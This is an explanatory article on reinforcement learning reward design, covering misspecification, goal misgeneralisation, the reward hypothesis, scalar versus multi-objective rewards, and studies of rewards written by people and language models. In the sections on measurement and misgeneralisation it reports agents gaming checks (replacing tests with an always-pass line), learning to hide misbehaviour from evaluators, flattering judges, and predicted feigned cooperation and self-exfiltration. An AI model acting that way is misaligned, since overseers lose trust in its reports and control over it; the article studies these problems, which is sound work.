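# Reward specification and sample inefficiency in reinforcement learning, and the case for other reward architectures

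## Reinforcement learning and the argument for changing its reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The term "reinforcement" comes from psychology, where it means an outcome that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it just did. In the more common kind of machine learning, a program studies examples that people have labelled with the right answer. A reinforcement learning program has no such labels and learns only how much reward its own choices bring, often after a delay. In chess, for example, a good opening move may not bring a reward until the game ends.

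Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that beat every human at Go and chess, to get robots to walk, and to improve language models. Two problems have persisted. It is hard to write a reward that produces the intended outcome, and learning complex behaviour can take millions of attempts, which is practical in a simulator but not on a physical machine. Some researchers conclude that either the source of the reward or its structure has to change. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what a reward is and what it does in training.

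### The learning loop

The learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is called the environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward.

In a simple example, a small wheeled robot has to carry a letter down a corridor of five squares, from square 1 to a letter tray on square 5. The state is the square the robot is on, and the two actions are left and right. Moving left from square 1 just bumps the robot into the wall. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives the robot a number for each step based on the state and the action. The robot gets 1 for the step that brings it onto square 5 and 0 for every other step. The trial ends when the robot reaches square 5, and somebody puts it back on square 1.

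A trial, which many papers call an "episode", is one attempt at the task from start to end and consists of many steps. Papers report how much experience an agent needed in either trials or steps. If each trial has a thousand steps, a million steps is only a thousand trials. An agent with higher sample efficiency needs less experience to reach a given level of performance.

The corridor reward is sparse, meaning it is zero until the attempt succeeds or fails. A dense reward would be nonzero at many or all steps, usually to indicate progress.

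The robot's rule for choosing actions is its policy. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin on every square". To compare policies we need a score for a whole run of rewards, and that score is the return:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When γ is below 1, it also keeps the sum finite for an agent that runs forever. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always goes right collects rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so its return from the start is 0.9³, or 0.729. If it bumps into the wall once first, the return drops to 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. Discounting therefore favours the faster robot, even though the designer did not include speed in the reward.

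Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. The value function gives the return that the agent can expect from each state under a given policy. Under "always go right", the values of squares 1 to 4 are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Under the coin toss, the value of square 1 is only about 0.27, because the robot wanders before it reaches the tray. A state can have a high value even if entering it gives no reward. The robot gets no reward for stepping onto square 4, for example, but that square has the highest value of the four because the tray is one move away.

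The definition of return implies that Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁, so the agent can learn before a trial ends. It can estimate the value of square 3 as the reward for moving to square 4 plus the discounted value it already assigns to square 4, and it can correct this estimate each time it passes through. It then becomes more likely to take actions that turned out better than the estimate and less likely to take those that turned out worse. The agent also has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and each try uses up steps. A real robot has camera images and joint angles instead of five squares, and a neural network instead of a table of values, but it learns through the same loop.

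### Reward, intention and what the agent comes to pursue

People use "goal" to mean the reward, what the designer wants, or what the trained agent ends up pursuing. These can all differ, even in the corridor.

The designer wants the robot to deliver the post, but the reward function depends only on the robot's position. This makes it a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer cares about. If the letter slips off on square 2, the robot still collects its full return on square 5. The mismatch between the written reward and the designer's intention is called reward misspecification. If the robot learned to drive in a way that shakes the letter off, because it moves faster without the load, it would be reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the written reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

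Now suppose the designer corrects the rule so that the robot earns 1 only when the letter lies in the tray. In every training trial, the tray stood at the right-hand end, so going right and dropping the letter at the end earned exactly as much as finding the tray and dropping the letter there. If the robot learned the "go right" policy, it will drop the letter on the bare floor when the tray is moved to the other end. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent learned to pursue the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

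The reward is a training signal that affects only which policy training produces. A finished agent often receives no reward and just runs the policy. The written reward can fail to match the designer's intention, and the agent can fail to learn the behavior that the reward favors. The argument for changing the reward is mostly about the first problem. Even if a better reward solved it completely, the corridor robot could still drop letters on the floor because of the second.

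### Reward architecture

An agent's reward architecture is the sources, number and form of its training signals, and the rule that combines them. In the usual architecture, a person writes a function that outputs a single number. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this manual reward engineering and gives the example of a simulated walking robot, whose reward has a term for staying upright, a term for moving forward and a penalty for effort. The designer adds these terms together beforehand, so the agent learns only from the total.

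Language models now write many reward functions. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a loop in which a model proposes reward code, a policy trains on it, and the model revises the code based on the results. The resulting reward is typically still a weighted sum written in advance, so having a model write it does not change its architecture.

Two families of alternatives depart further from the hand-written reward. In one, the reward is learned from people's judgements and examples. A person demonstrates the task or says which of two attempts was better, and a model fitted to these responses produces the reward. The agent usually still maximises a single number, but nobody has written the rule that produces it.

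In the other family, the agent generates the reward internally. The designer might give a robot an internal quantity such as energy, choose a set point (the level the robot should maintain), and reward whatever brings the quantity closer to that level. This approach is modeled on animals. Hamidi and Deacon (2026) point out in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* that in artificial intelligence an engineer provides the reward function, whereas theories of animal motivation derive reward from the body's need to keep its vital variables within bounds, and trace the set points to evolution. (Whether a single number can express every such need, or every goal, is disputed.) A machine has no such evolutionary past, so some person or process still has to choose its internal quantities and their levels.

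Moving the reward inside the agent also has a practical drawback. Mathewson (2024) observes in *The Reward Problem* that an external reward lets researchers compare different agents on the same task using the same score. They lose that comparison if each agent has its own reward. In exchange, the environment's builder no longer has to design a reward for it.

### The argument

Put into numbered form, the case for a new architecture is this:

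1. For complex tasks, designers cannot write a reward function whose maximisation yields the outcome they intend.
2. Learning complex behaviour from reward takes millions of trials.
3. A physical agent cannot have millions of trials.
4. A different reward architecture would ease these difficulties.

Therefore, agents that are to do complex things in the physical world should have a different reward architecture.

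Specifying a reward and learning from it efficiently are separate problems. Mathewson, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calls the question of where reward comes from "the Reward Problem" and distinguishes it from maximising a given reward with little data. An agent with a wrong reward would learn the wrong thing even if it had unlimited trials, and a robot with a perfect reward might still need more trials than its motors could survive. In practice the problems are linked, because the designer chooses one reward function, which has to both express the intended goal and be easy to learn from. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* treats this as a central difficulty of the field, since some rewards are easy to learn from but poorly matched to what the designer intends, while others are well matched but too sparse to learn from.

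The strength of the argument depends a good deal on what "cannot" means. In premise 1 it could mean that no adequate reward function exists, that one exists but nobody can find it, or only that finding it takes many drafts. The last reading is the weakest and the easiest to defend, but it gives the least reason to abandon hand-written rewards, since a designer can write many drafts. In premise 3 the limit is partly time. At a minute per trial, one robot running day and night would need about 23 months to complete a million trials. That is impractical for many tasks, but a hundred robots sharing what they learn would need only about a week.

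The conclusion does not follow without premise 4, which often goes unstated. Premises 1 to 3 describe a problem but give no reason to change the reward in particular. Someone could accept all three and reply that the robot should practise in a simulator, plan with a world model (a model of how the environment responds to actions), or begin with pretraining (learning from large amounts of existing data before any trial and error on the task). Each of these methods is meant to reduce the number of trials the robot needs, and could leave the reward function unchanged. They do less to make the reward easier to specify, so that difficulty would need another solution.

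Premise 4 also claims both that a new architecture makes it easier to get the outcome the designer intends and that it reduces the number of trials. An architecture might do either without the other. It might also replace the work of writing a reward function with less visible work, such as collecting thousands of human judgements or choosing set points and weighing them against each other. A fair comparison would be with an ordinary reward designed with the same effort.

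### Who argues for it, and who does not

Few authors defend all four premises together. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues mainly that rewards are hard to specify, since nobody knows what reward function would make a powerful agent care about people. Byrnes wants reward function design to become its own field and suggests the innate drives of the human brain as one source of ideas. Mathewson is concerned about labour, arguing that reinforcement learning will not work in the real world if a person must first define the reward for every new task. Mathewson still expects rewards to come from people, through models trained on large collections of human judgements.

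Other proposals start from the agent's physical embodiment. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to specify a reward that works across all the conditions of physical deployment. The paper proposes active inference instead, in which the agent acts to bring about states that its own probabilistic model marks as preferred. Its argument from physical conditions concerns deadlines, missing sensor data and fluctuating power, not the number of trials. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) object that current systems cope badly with new situations and have no motive of their own to look after anyone. They propose agents that can suffer damage and die, and therefore have to maintain themselves, and they develop the idea within reinforcement learning.

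None of these cases for changing the reward relies much on trial counts. The step from "learning takes too many trials" to "the reward must change" therefore has fewer explicit defenders than any other part of the argument.

David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, expect fairly ordinary rewards to suffice. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that agents will gain superhuman abilities chiefly by learning from far more experience of their own. The rewards would come from measurable consequences in the world, such as exam results for a language tutor or resting heart rate for a health assistant. The paper cites the argument that even one such signal, pursued well enough, may be enough to produce broad intelligence, since a simple goal in a complex environment can demand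 many skills.

In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with its user and environment and outputs a single number as the reward, and the user's feedback keeps adjusting that network. They do not claim that designers will get the reward right at the first attempt. A bad reward could then be corrected along the way, although they grant that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. By the definition above, this already changes the architecture somewhat, because the reward comes from a new source, but the agent still maximises one number. Silver and Sutton could therefore accept a mild version of premise 4 and still reject the conclusion that this number must be abandoned.

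They disagree with the argument more sharply about experience. They treat a large amount of it as what makes agents capable, whereas premise 2 treats it as a drawback. They do accept that physical experience, such as operating a robot or running a drug trial, cannot be gathered faster than real time. They list this among the possible safety benefits of their approach, because it could limit how quickly AI systems improve themselves.

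## What a reward function has to say to pick out an intended outcome

The argument's first premise is that designers cannot write a reward whose maximisation gives the outcome they intend. The problem is easiest to see with a simple goal. Suppose a designer wants to train a kitchen robot to ensure that a cup is on the shelf.

### From a goal to a reward

The first draft gives the robot 1 on the step when the cup comes to rest on the shelf, which ends the trial, and 0 on every other step. The robot can earn the 1 by any route, including one through a stack of plates, and even if it chips the cup or leaves it so close to the edge that it falls a minute later. The designer also has to decide how to detect that the cup is on the shelf. If the test is whether a camera detects a cup shape at a certain height, the robot can get the reward by holding the cup up in front of the shelf.

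Changing when the robot receives the reward doesn't specify what should happen after the cup reaches the shelf. If the trial continues and the robot receives 1 whenever the cup arrives, it can get more reward by repeatedly taking the cup down and putting it back. If it receives 1 for every step the cup stays on the shelf, it gets more reward by stopping people from drinking from the cup.

A designer can add a term for each omission, but every term needs a weight, and the right weight depends on the other terms. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99. The short route takes 20 steps and always breaks a plate on step 10. The careful route takes 30 steps and breaks a plate on step 10 in only 2% of trials. With no penalty for plates, the short route returns 0.99¹⁹, or 0.826, and the careful route 0.99²⁹, or 0.747, so the robot learns to take the short route. A penalty of more than about 0.09 per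 plate makes the careful route better. Above about 41, the expected penalty on the careful route outweighs the reward for the cup, and the robot's best policy is to stand still.

Now suppose the motors run hot, and the designer adds a movement penalty of 0.01 per step. This reduces the total reward for the longer route more than for the shorter one, and the plate penalty now has to lie between about 0.18 and 27. With a plate penalty of 0.1, which worked before, the robot breaks plates again.

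That is still a wide range, but this kitchen contains only one kind of breakable object. A real kitchen also has glasses, a cat and people, and the designer has to decide how large the penalty for harming each of them should be relative to everything else. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes an earlier remark that it is hard to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

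When a reward combines several scores, their ranges and weights can guarantee that some outcomes rank above others. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) studies AI agents that search for information to answer questions. Its reward adds a bonus for progress in the search to a score for the answer. Both run from 0 to 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. But a partly correct answer can still outrank a better one. An answer that scores 0.6 after a perfect search gets 0.85 in total, which beats an answer that scores 0.8 after a search that found nothing. Before choosing the weight, the researchers tried several values on 3,840 saved attempts to see how often the bonus reversed the order of two answers.

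### What the reward can depend on

A reward can depend only on what a person or sensor measures. If the robot chips the cup and turns the chip towards the wall, where the camera can't see it, the robot avoids the penalty for chips and gets the same reward as if it had been careful.

Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* that a negative reward for lying and stealing looks the same as a negative reward for getting caught lying and stealing. An agent in training will sometimes break a rule unnoticed and gain from it, so Byrnes expects it to learn to avoid getting caught. A larger penalty deters open misbehaviour, but it also makes hiding more valuable. If the penalty is 10, cutting the chance of detection from 20% to 10% reduces the expected penalty by 1. If the penalty is 100, the same concealment reduces it by 10.

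Byrnes also predicts that powerful agents trained in this way will pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control. This prediction is about future systems, and the point about measurement is not enough to support it. Experimental evidence supports the weaker claim that training can reward the appearance of good work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate.

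Byrnes suggests letting the reward depend partly on what is going on inside the agent, as Byrnes thinks human social drives do. This would widen what the reward can cover, but it would also add another measurement that could be wrong.

### The reward hypothesis

The problems so far have come from badly written rewards. Whether a good enough reward always exists is a separate question. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out the conditions goals must meet for this to be true.

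They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. In one history the cup arrives late and every plate survives, and in another it arrives early and a plate breaks. The preferences also cover gambles, such as a 50% chance of each. A reward on single steps can match these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
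2. Transitivity: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better after the designer mixes the same third option into both with the same probability.
4. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1. It can weaken the preference but never reverse it.

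The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility u, which is a number for each whole history. The fifth allows this number to break down into rewards for single steps:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t is the first step, r(t) is the reward for t, and h is the rest of the history. This has the same form as the return, except that the discount may vary from step to step.

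Each axiom rules out some goals. Completeness excludes values that a person cannot compare at all. Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as possible examples. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must reject incomparable and incommensurable goals. Continuity excludes absolute priorities, such as the view that no number of shelved cups could justify any added risk of injuring someone. The designer of the cup reward probably doesn't need incomparable values but may need the rule about injuries.

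### A simple task that no reward on single steps can express

A fairly ordinary task can violate the fifth axiom. Abel and colleagues define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (step-by-step records of what the agent did). The rankings may leave some pairs unranked. For each definition, they prove that some tasks have no matching reward function that depends only on the current step.

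Their example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. In a kitchen version, the robot visits the left shelf and then the right, and puts a cup or a plate on each. The owner wants cups on one shelf and plates on the other, and doesn't care which is which. The state records only which shelf the robot is at. Let the rewards on the left shelf be a for a cup and b for a plate, and on the right shelf c for a cup and d for a plate.

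| Left shelf | Right shelf | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | plate | a + γd | yes |
| plate | cup | b + γc | yes |
| cup | cup | a + γc | no |
| plate | plate | b + γd | no |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. Because the totals are equal, no choice of the four numbers can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

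The fifth axiom fails here because the first step reverses the preference about the second. After a cup on the left, a plate on the right is better, and after a plate on the left, a cup is better. The designer can fix this easily by having the state also record what is on the left shelf, then giving a reward of 1 for putting the other item on the right. The designer could also use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward with several components can pick out any set of deterministic policies. In the kitchen, one component could count cups and another plates, and the owner would accept any policy that scores on both.

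Abel and colleagues also tested how common such tasks are. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, in batches of 200, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Random sets of policies don't much resemble what people want robots to do, so the result is little evidence of how often a designer would run into the problem. Adding history to the state doesn't always solve the problem, because the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length, and a reward that depends on all of them is very hard to learn from.

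### One number or several

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it. They distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, which is that rewards can express every goal. Their claim is about the abilities an agent would develop while pursuing almost any single goal in a rich environment, and they don't ask whether anyone wanted the result. A kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness would need perception, memory, and enough social skill to get children to make less mess. An agent that earns 1 for each round pebble it collects might end up building a corporation to collect pebbles.

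In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They also reject the assumption that the reward can be a scalar, meaning a single number. Silver and colleagues say that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss some good compromises.

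Suppose three policies get these scores for speed and care: 10 and 0 for a hasty one, 0 and 10 for a timid one, and 4 and 4 for a moderate one. If the weights add up to 1, the moderate policy always totals 4, while one of the others always totals at least 5, so no such weights make the moderate policy the best. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a general version of this. If any single reward ranks all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several rewards, a weighted sum of those rewards does too. A single reward therefore can't reproduce strict priorities, thresholds or rules that maximise the lowest score, except in degenerate cases. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) similarly argues that in a weighted sum, a gain in user satisfaction can offset a violation of safety or privacy that should be non-negotiable. Learning the reward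 from people doesn't remove the difficulty, since a scalar fitted to human comparisons can merge distinct criteria, as *LEMUR* (2026) notes.

The best reply in defense of scalar rewards is that a robot can choose between hasty and timid policies at random. If it tosses a coin before each trial and is hasty on heads and timid on tails, it averages 5 for speed and 5 for care, which beats the moderate policy on both. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general result: in the standard discounted setting, the achievable average scores form a convex set, and for each point on its outer edge, some set of weights recovers that point. Weighted sums therefore miss no worthwhile trade-off when policies are judged by their average scores.

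The coin toss is acceptable only if the owner cares about averages. Someone who wants tolerable service every evening won't be happy with a robot that is reckless one evening and useless the next. The reward also can't ensure that the robot tosses the coin, because at equal weights the hasty policy, the timid policy and the coin toss all earn 5, so training could produce any of them.

Hamidi and Deacon, who also criticise scalar reward, concede that having many drives does not by itself defeat it. If thirst is part of the state, a single reward can value water more when the agent is thirsty. Their objection is about limits. Suppose the owner allows a broken plate in at most 10% of trials and otherwise wants speed. Of the two routes above, the careful one meets the limit and the short one doesn't, but the best policy is to take the short route in about 8 of every 100 trials, which uses up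 the allowance. Under the owner's instruction, then, a mixture of the two routes is better than either alone. This violates independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a similar case. No expected sum of rewards can reproduce this ranking, because a mixture's expected return is an average of the two routes' returns and so never exceeds the larger one.

I would not count this as a clear win for limits, though.

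If the robot smashed plates on purpose because it was still under the limit, its owner would probably decide that the limit was badly written too.

The two sides also disagree about which problem is the general one. Silver and colleagues say that solutions to specialised problems, such as learning with several objectives, do not usually generalise, while a solution to the general problem covers the special cases. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a single reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. They are right by definition, and keeping rewards separate also has a practical benefit. An agent that keeps speed and care separate can learn about both and switch quickly when the owner's priorities change, but one that has only ever received the total has no basis for doing this.

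### A reward that exists and a reward somebody can write

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that even if a single number is always enough, we may not be able to write a suitable reward. We can describe a squirrel as maximising a number called "survival", but this does not help anyone construct a reward that would make a machine behave like a squirrel.

Most of the existence proofs assume that the designer already has information that is hard to obtain. Skalse and Abate note that for any fixed, deterministic policy, some reward makes that policy optimal. The designer could assign a reward of 1 to the action the policy takes in each state and 0 to any other, but would then need to know the right action in every state, which is what training was supposed to find out. Abel and colleagues provide an efficient algorithm that finds a matching reward or reports that none exists, but it requires a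 complete description of how the environment responds to actions and a specification of which behaviour is acceptable. Bowling and colleagues show that the first four axioms suffice if the reward may depend on the entire history, but computing such a reward could require a memory of everything that has happened.

Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a matching reward in each of several environments and still have no single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate give the example of requiring that an agent always be able to return to its starting point. In a known building, the designer could list the places with no way back and penalise the agent for entering them, but no ordinary reward function expresses the requirement in every building.

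Skalse and Abate argue that a reward function must rank imperfect policies correctly as well as the best one, because training on complex tasks rarely finds the best policy. The best policy under a cup reward could be flawless, yet the same reward could score a robot that breaks plates above one that is only slow.

The strongest reading of premise 1, that no adequate reward exists, therefore holds for certain kinds of goal, such as hard limits and incomparable values. For something like the cup, adding information to the state will often fix the problem. The weaker reading, that an adequate reward exists but nobody can find it, covers many more tasks. The theorems do not settle whether it is true, because that depends on how well people do when they try to find one.

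### Misspecification, hacking and misgeneralisation

Reward misspecification is a fault in the written rule, as in the experiment with human evaluators, where the feedback favoured convincing answers when the aim was correct ones. Reward hacking is something the agent does. In Byrnes's example, a program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests replaces the tests with a line that always reports success. A misspecified reward need not lead to disaster. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we cannot tell whether a policy is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic just from knowing that the proxy it was trained on can differ from the true reward.

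Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward has no fault. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game where the player must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

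*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert partner visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following and collected repeated negative rewards, even though it could observe them. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a failure of ability rather than of goal.

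As with the corridor robot and its tray, a better reward could not have prevented the CoinRun failure, because running to the end and fetching the coin were the same behaviour in every training level. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the same point about a model trained to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict either what is correct or what the human engineer would say, because both strategies are optimal on the training data.

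Test scores can also hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, an agent trained for 200 million steps got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, close to the baseline agent's 55.50%. The trained agent was not seeking the coin and often picked it up only because it was on the way.

Further training with the correct reward could fix such an agent after it makes a mistake. Byrnes objects that this would be too late for some plans, such as the agent copying itself out of the laboratory.

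Changing the levels did help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin much more reliably. This is an easy fix for a designer who knows that the coin's position is the problem. In another of their experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had distinguished colour from shape, and the designer would have had to think of that difference beforehand. If every cup in the kitchen robot's training was white, even a perfect reward for putting cups on the shelf could produce a robot that shelves white things.

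## How reward functions written by people and by language models turn out

Experiments can test whether designers are able to find an adequate reward. Researchers usually pick a task with an agreed measure of success, train an agent on a proposed reward, and see how well the agent does on that measure.

### Experts tuning rewards by hand

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could on a very small task. The agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and tries to spend as many of 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the reward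 per step for each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

This task has a simple correct reward, which is 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for every other step. Any of the available algorithms could learn from that reward, but 97% of the participants adjusted the numbers to guide the agent along the way. The researchers then worked out the best policy under each submitted reward. That policy behaved correctly for 83% of the rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

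One participant's reward function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. Waiting beside the water earns about 0.5 a step. In the hardest layout the food is nine steps away, so the agent has a 39% chance of getting there before it becomes thirsty. If it gets there in time, it eats for about ten steps at 1 each and then walks back hungry and thirsty at −0.05 a step. Even a successful round trip averages about 0.5 a step, and failed trips earn less, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry.

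Most participants (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned rewards to match. Being only hungry is better than being hungry and thirsty, but the agent collects the reward again on every step it remains only hungry. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can be overfit to a learning algorithm, so that it works well with that algorithm and badly with others. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the grid task and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. They then used four algorithms to test 107 rewards that participants had written, and the highest correlation between any two algorithms was 0.25. One reward scored 232,055 with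 one algorithm and 107 with another.

In the study with participants, 15 of the 22 people eligible for this test submitted a reward that did much worse than one of their own earlier drafts on at least one of three standard algorithms. I find this less worrying than the 53% who failed to express the task, because a reward whose best policy is to sit by the water is wrong whatever the algorithm. Participants were told to train the best agent with an algorithm of their choice, so they had little reason to care how their reward would do with another.

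This was a single toy task, and professionals don't design rewards in an hour for an unfamiliar grid. But trial and error is normal practice. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had used it to design their most recent reward.

Published work has similar problems. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They wrote eight sanity checks for reward functions and studied ten of the publications in detail, usually by corresponding with the people who wrote them. Using these checks, they found several faults that recurred across the publications. Booth and colleagues note that every reward function in the review was developed by trial and error.

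The checks are hard to apply, though. One is whether the reward unintentionally encourages bad behaviour, which *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers impractical to verify by hand for something as complicated as driving. The review found no other comprehensive method for validating a reward.

Some of the difficulty of writing reward functions may have little to do with rewards themselves. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, asked people without AI expertise to get a particular behaviour from an agent, either by stating the goal it should reach or by assigning rewards. The participants strongly preferred stating goals but were about as accurate with rewards. In simple tasks like these, then, assigning numbers is not the main obstacle, and people also leave things out when they describe a goal.

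### Having a language model write the reward

Since 2023, much of the trial and error has moved to language models. In Eureka, the best-known system, a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a separate policy on each and scores the results. It keeps the best reward function, shows the model how the value of each term changed during training, prompts it for improved versions, and then repeats the process.

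*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* follows one round of reward design by a language model, for a task in which a robot arm has to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, all of which ran without errors. After a million training steps with each, the best one produced a policy that succeeded 89% of the time, and the worst produced one that never succeeded.

The problem that the loop tries to solve has a formal statement:

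R* = argmax_R E[F(A(R))]

R is a candidate reward, A(R) is the policy that training produces from it, and F is the score the designer uses to judge the policy. The best reward, R*, is the one whose trained policy gets the highest expected score. The agent doesn't have to see F. A reward for grasping might include terms for the distance to the object and for touching it, while F counts how often the robot picks up the object.

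Eureka's successors mostly differ in how they judge policies and how many reward functions they keep. REvolve keeps several groups of reward functions and combines the better ones. In its original version, people compared videos of the trained policies. CARD writes one reward function per round and discards it before training if it ranks stored failures above stored successes. An interactive version of Text2Reward takes written comments from a person who has watched the policy.

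*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with fixed scores) of 21 simulated robot tasks, from opening drawers to feeding a patient, and uses it to compare six published methods. The same model, Claude Opus 5, wrote every reward, and each search trained 40 policies, except for CARD, which trained four. REvolve did best overall, though another method beat it on the humanoid tasks. The other five methods could not be reliably told apart by overall performance.

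They also tested 30 individual design choices and found that only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of a policy that had earned the most under its own reward during training, in case it got worse later
- summarising the feedback for the language model
- ranking rewards by whether the policy completed the task
- showing the model its last four rounds of work

Many of the other choices, including several of the team's own ideas, made no clear difference. The team combined some simple choices through a small search of 24 configurations, and the two resulting methods came first and second overall.

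The revised rewards did not become more like the reference reward, the hand-written reward that comes with each task. The team measured the distance between the two in 40 combinations of method and simple robot-arm task. From the first round to the last, the distance fell significantly in one combination and rose in ten. Being closer to the reference reward also did not predict a better score. Quite different rewards can train good policies, which fits with Booth and colleagues' finding that a reward's usefulness depends on the algorithm that learns from it.

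### Bad drafts and what repairs them

Reward functions that a language model writes in a single attempt vary widely in quality. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied tasks with sparse rewards, mainly in small grid worlds. In one task, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Without any extra reward for progress, agents succeeded in 2.3% of trials at the end of training. A reward from one request to a small language model raised the average to 58.3%, but the standard deviation was 47 points, because most of the rewards either worked well or hardly worked at all. When they trained agents on every combination of five generated rewards and five random starting points, the choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variation in success (with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%).

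One of the bad rewards gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. Fifty steps earned a full point wherever they led, so the agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. This is a classic case of reward hacking, in which a bonus meant to encourage progress yields more reward than finishing. Other drafts failed because they contained errors about the simulator, such as mixed-up number codes for the agent's actions. In another grid world, where the agent had to get past lava, the success rate was 38.2% with the generated rewards, compared with 64.4% with no extra reward.

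The researchers then added a repair step. After a short training run, a program checked for warning signs, such as a high reward with a low success rate, and the language model revised its reward code. The success rate in the key-and-door task rose to 97.6%, close to the 100% achieved with a hand-written reward. In a harder task set in a corridor, it rose from 31.2% to 86.7%, compared with 29.2% for a hand-written reward.

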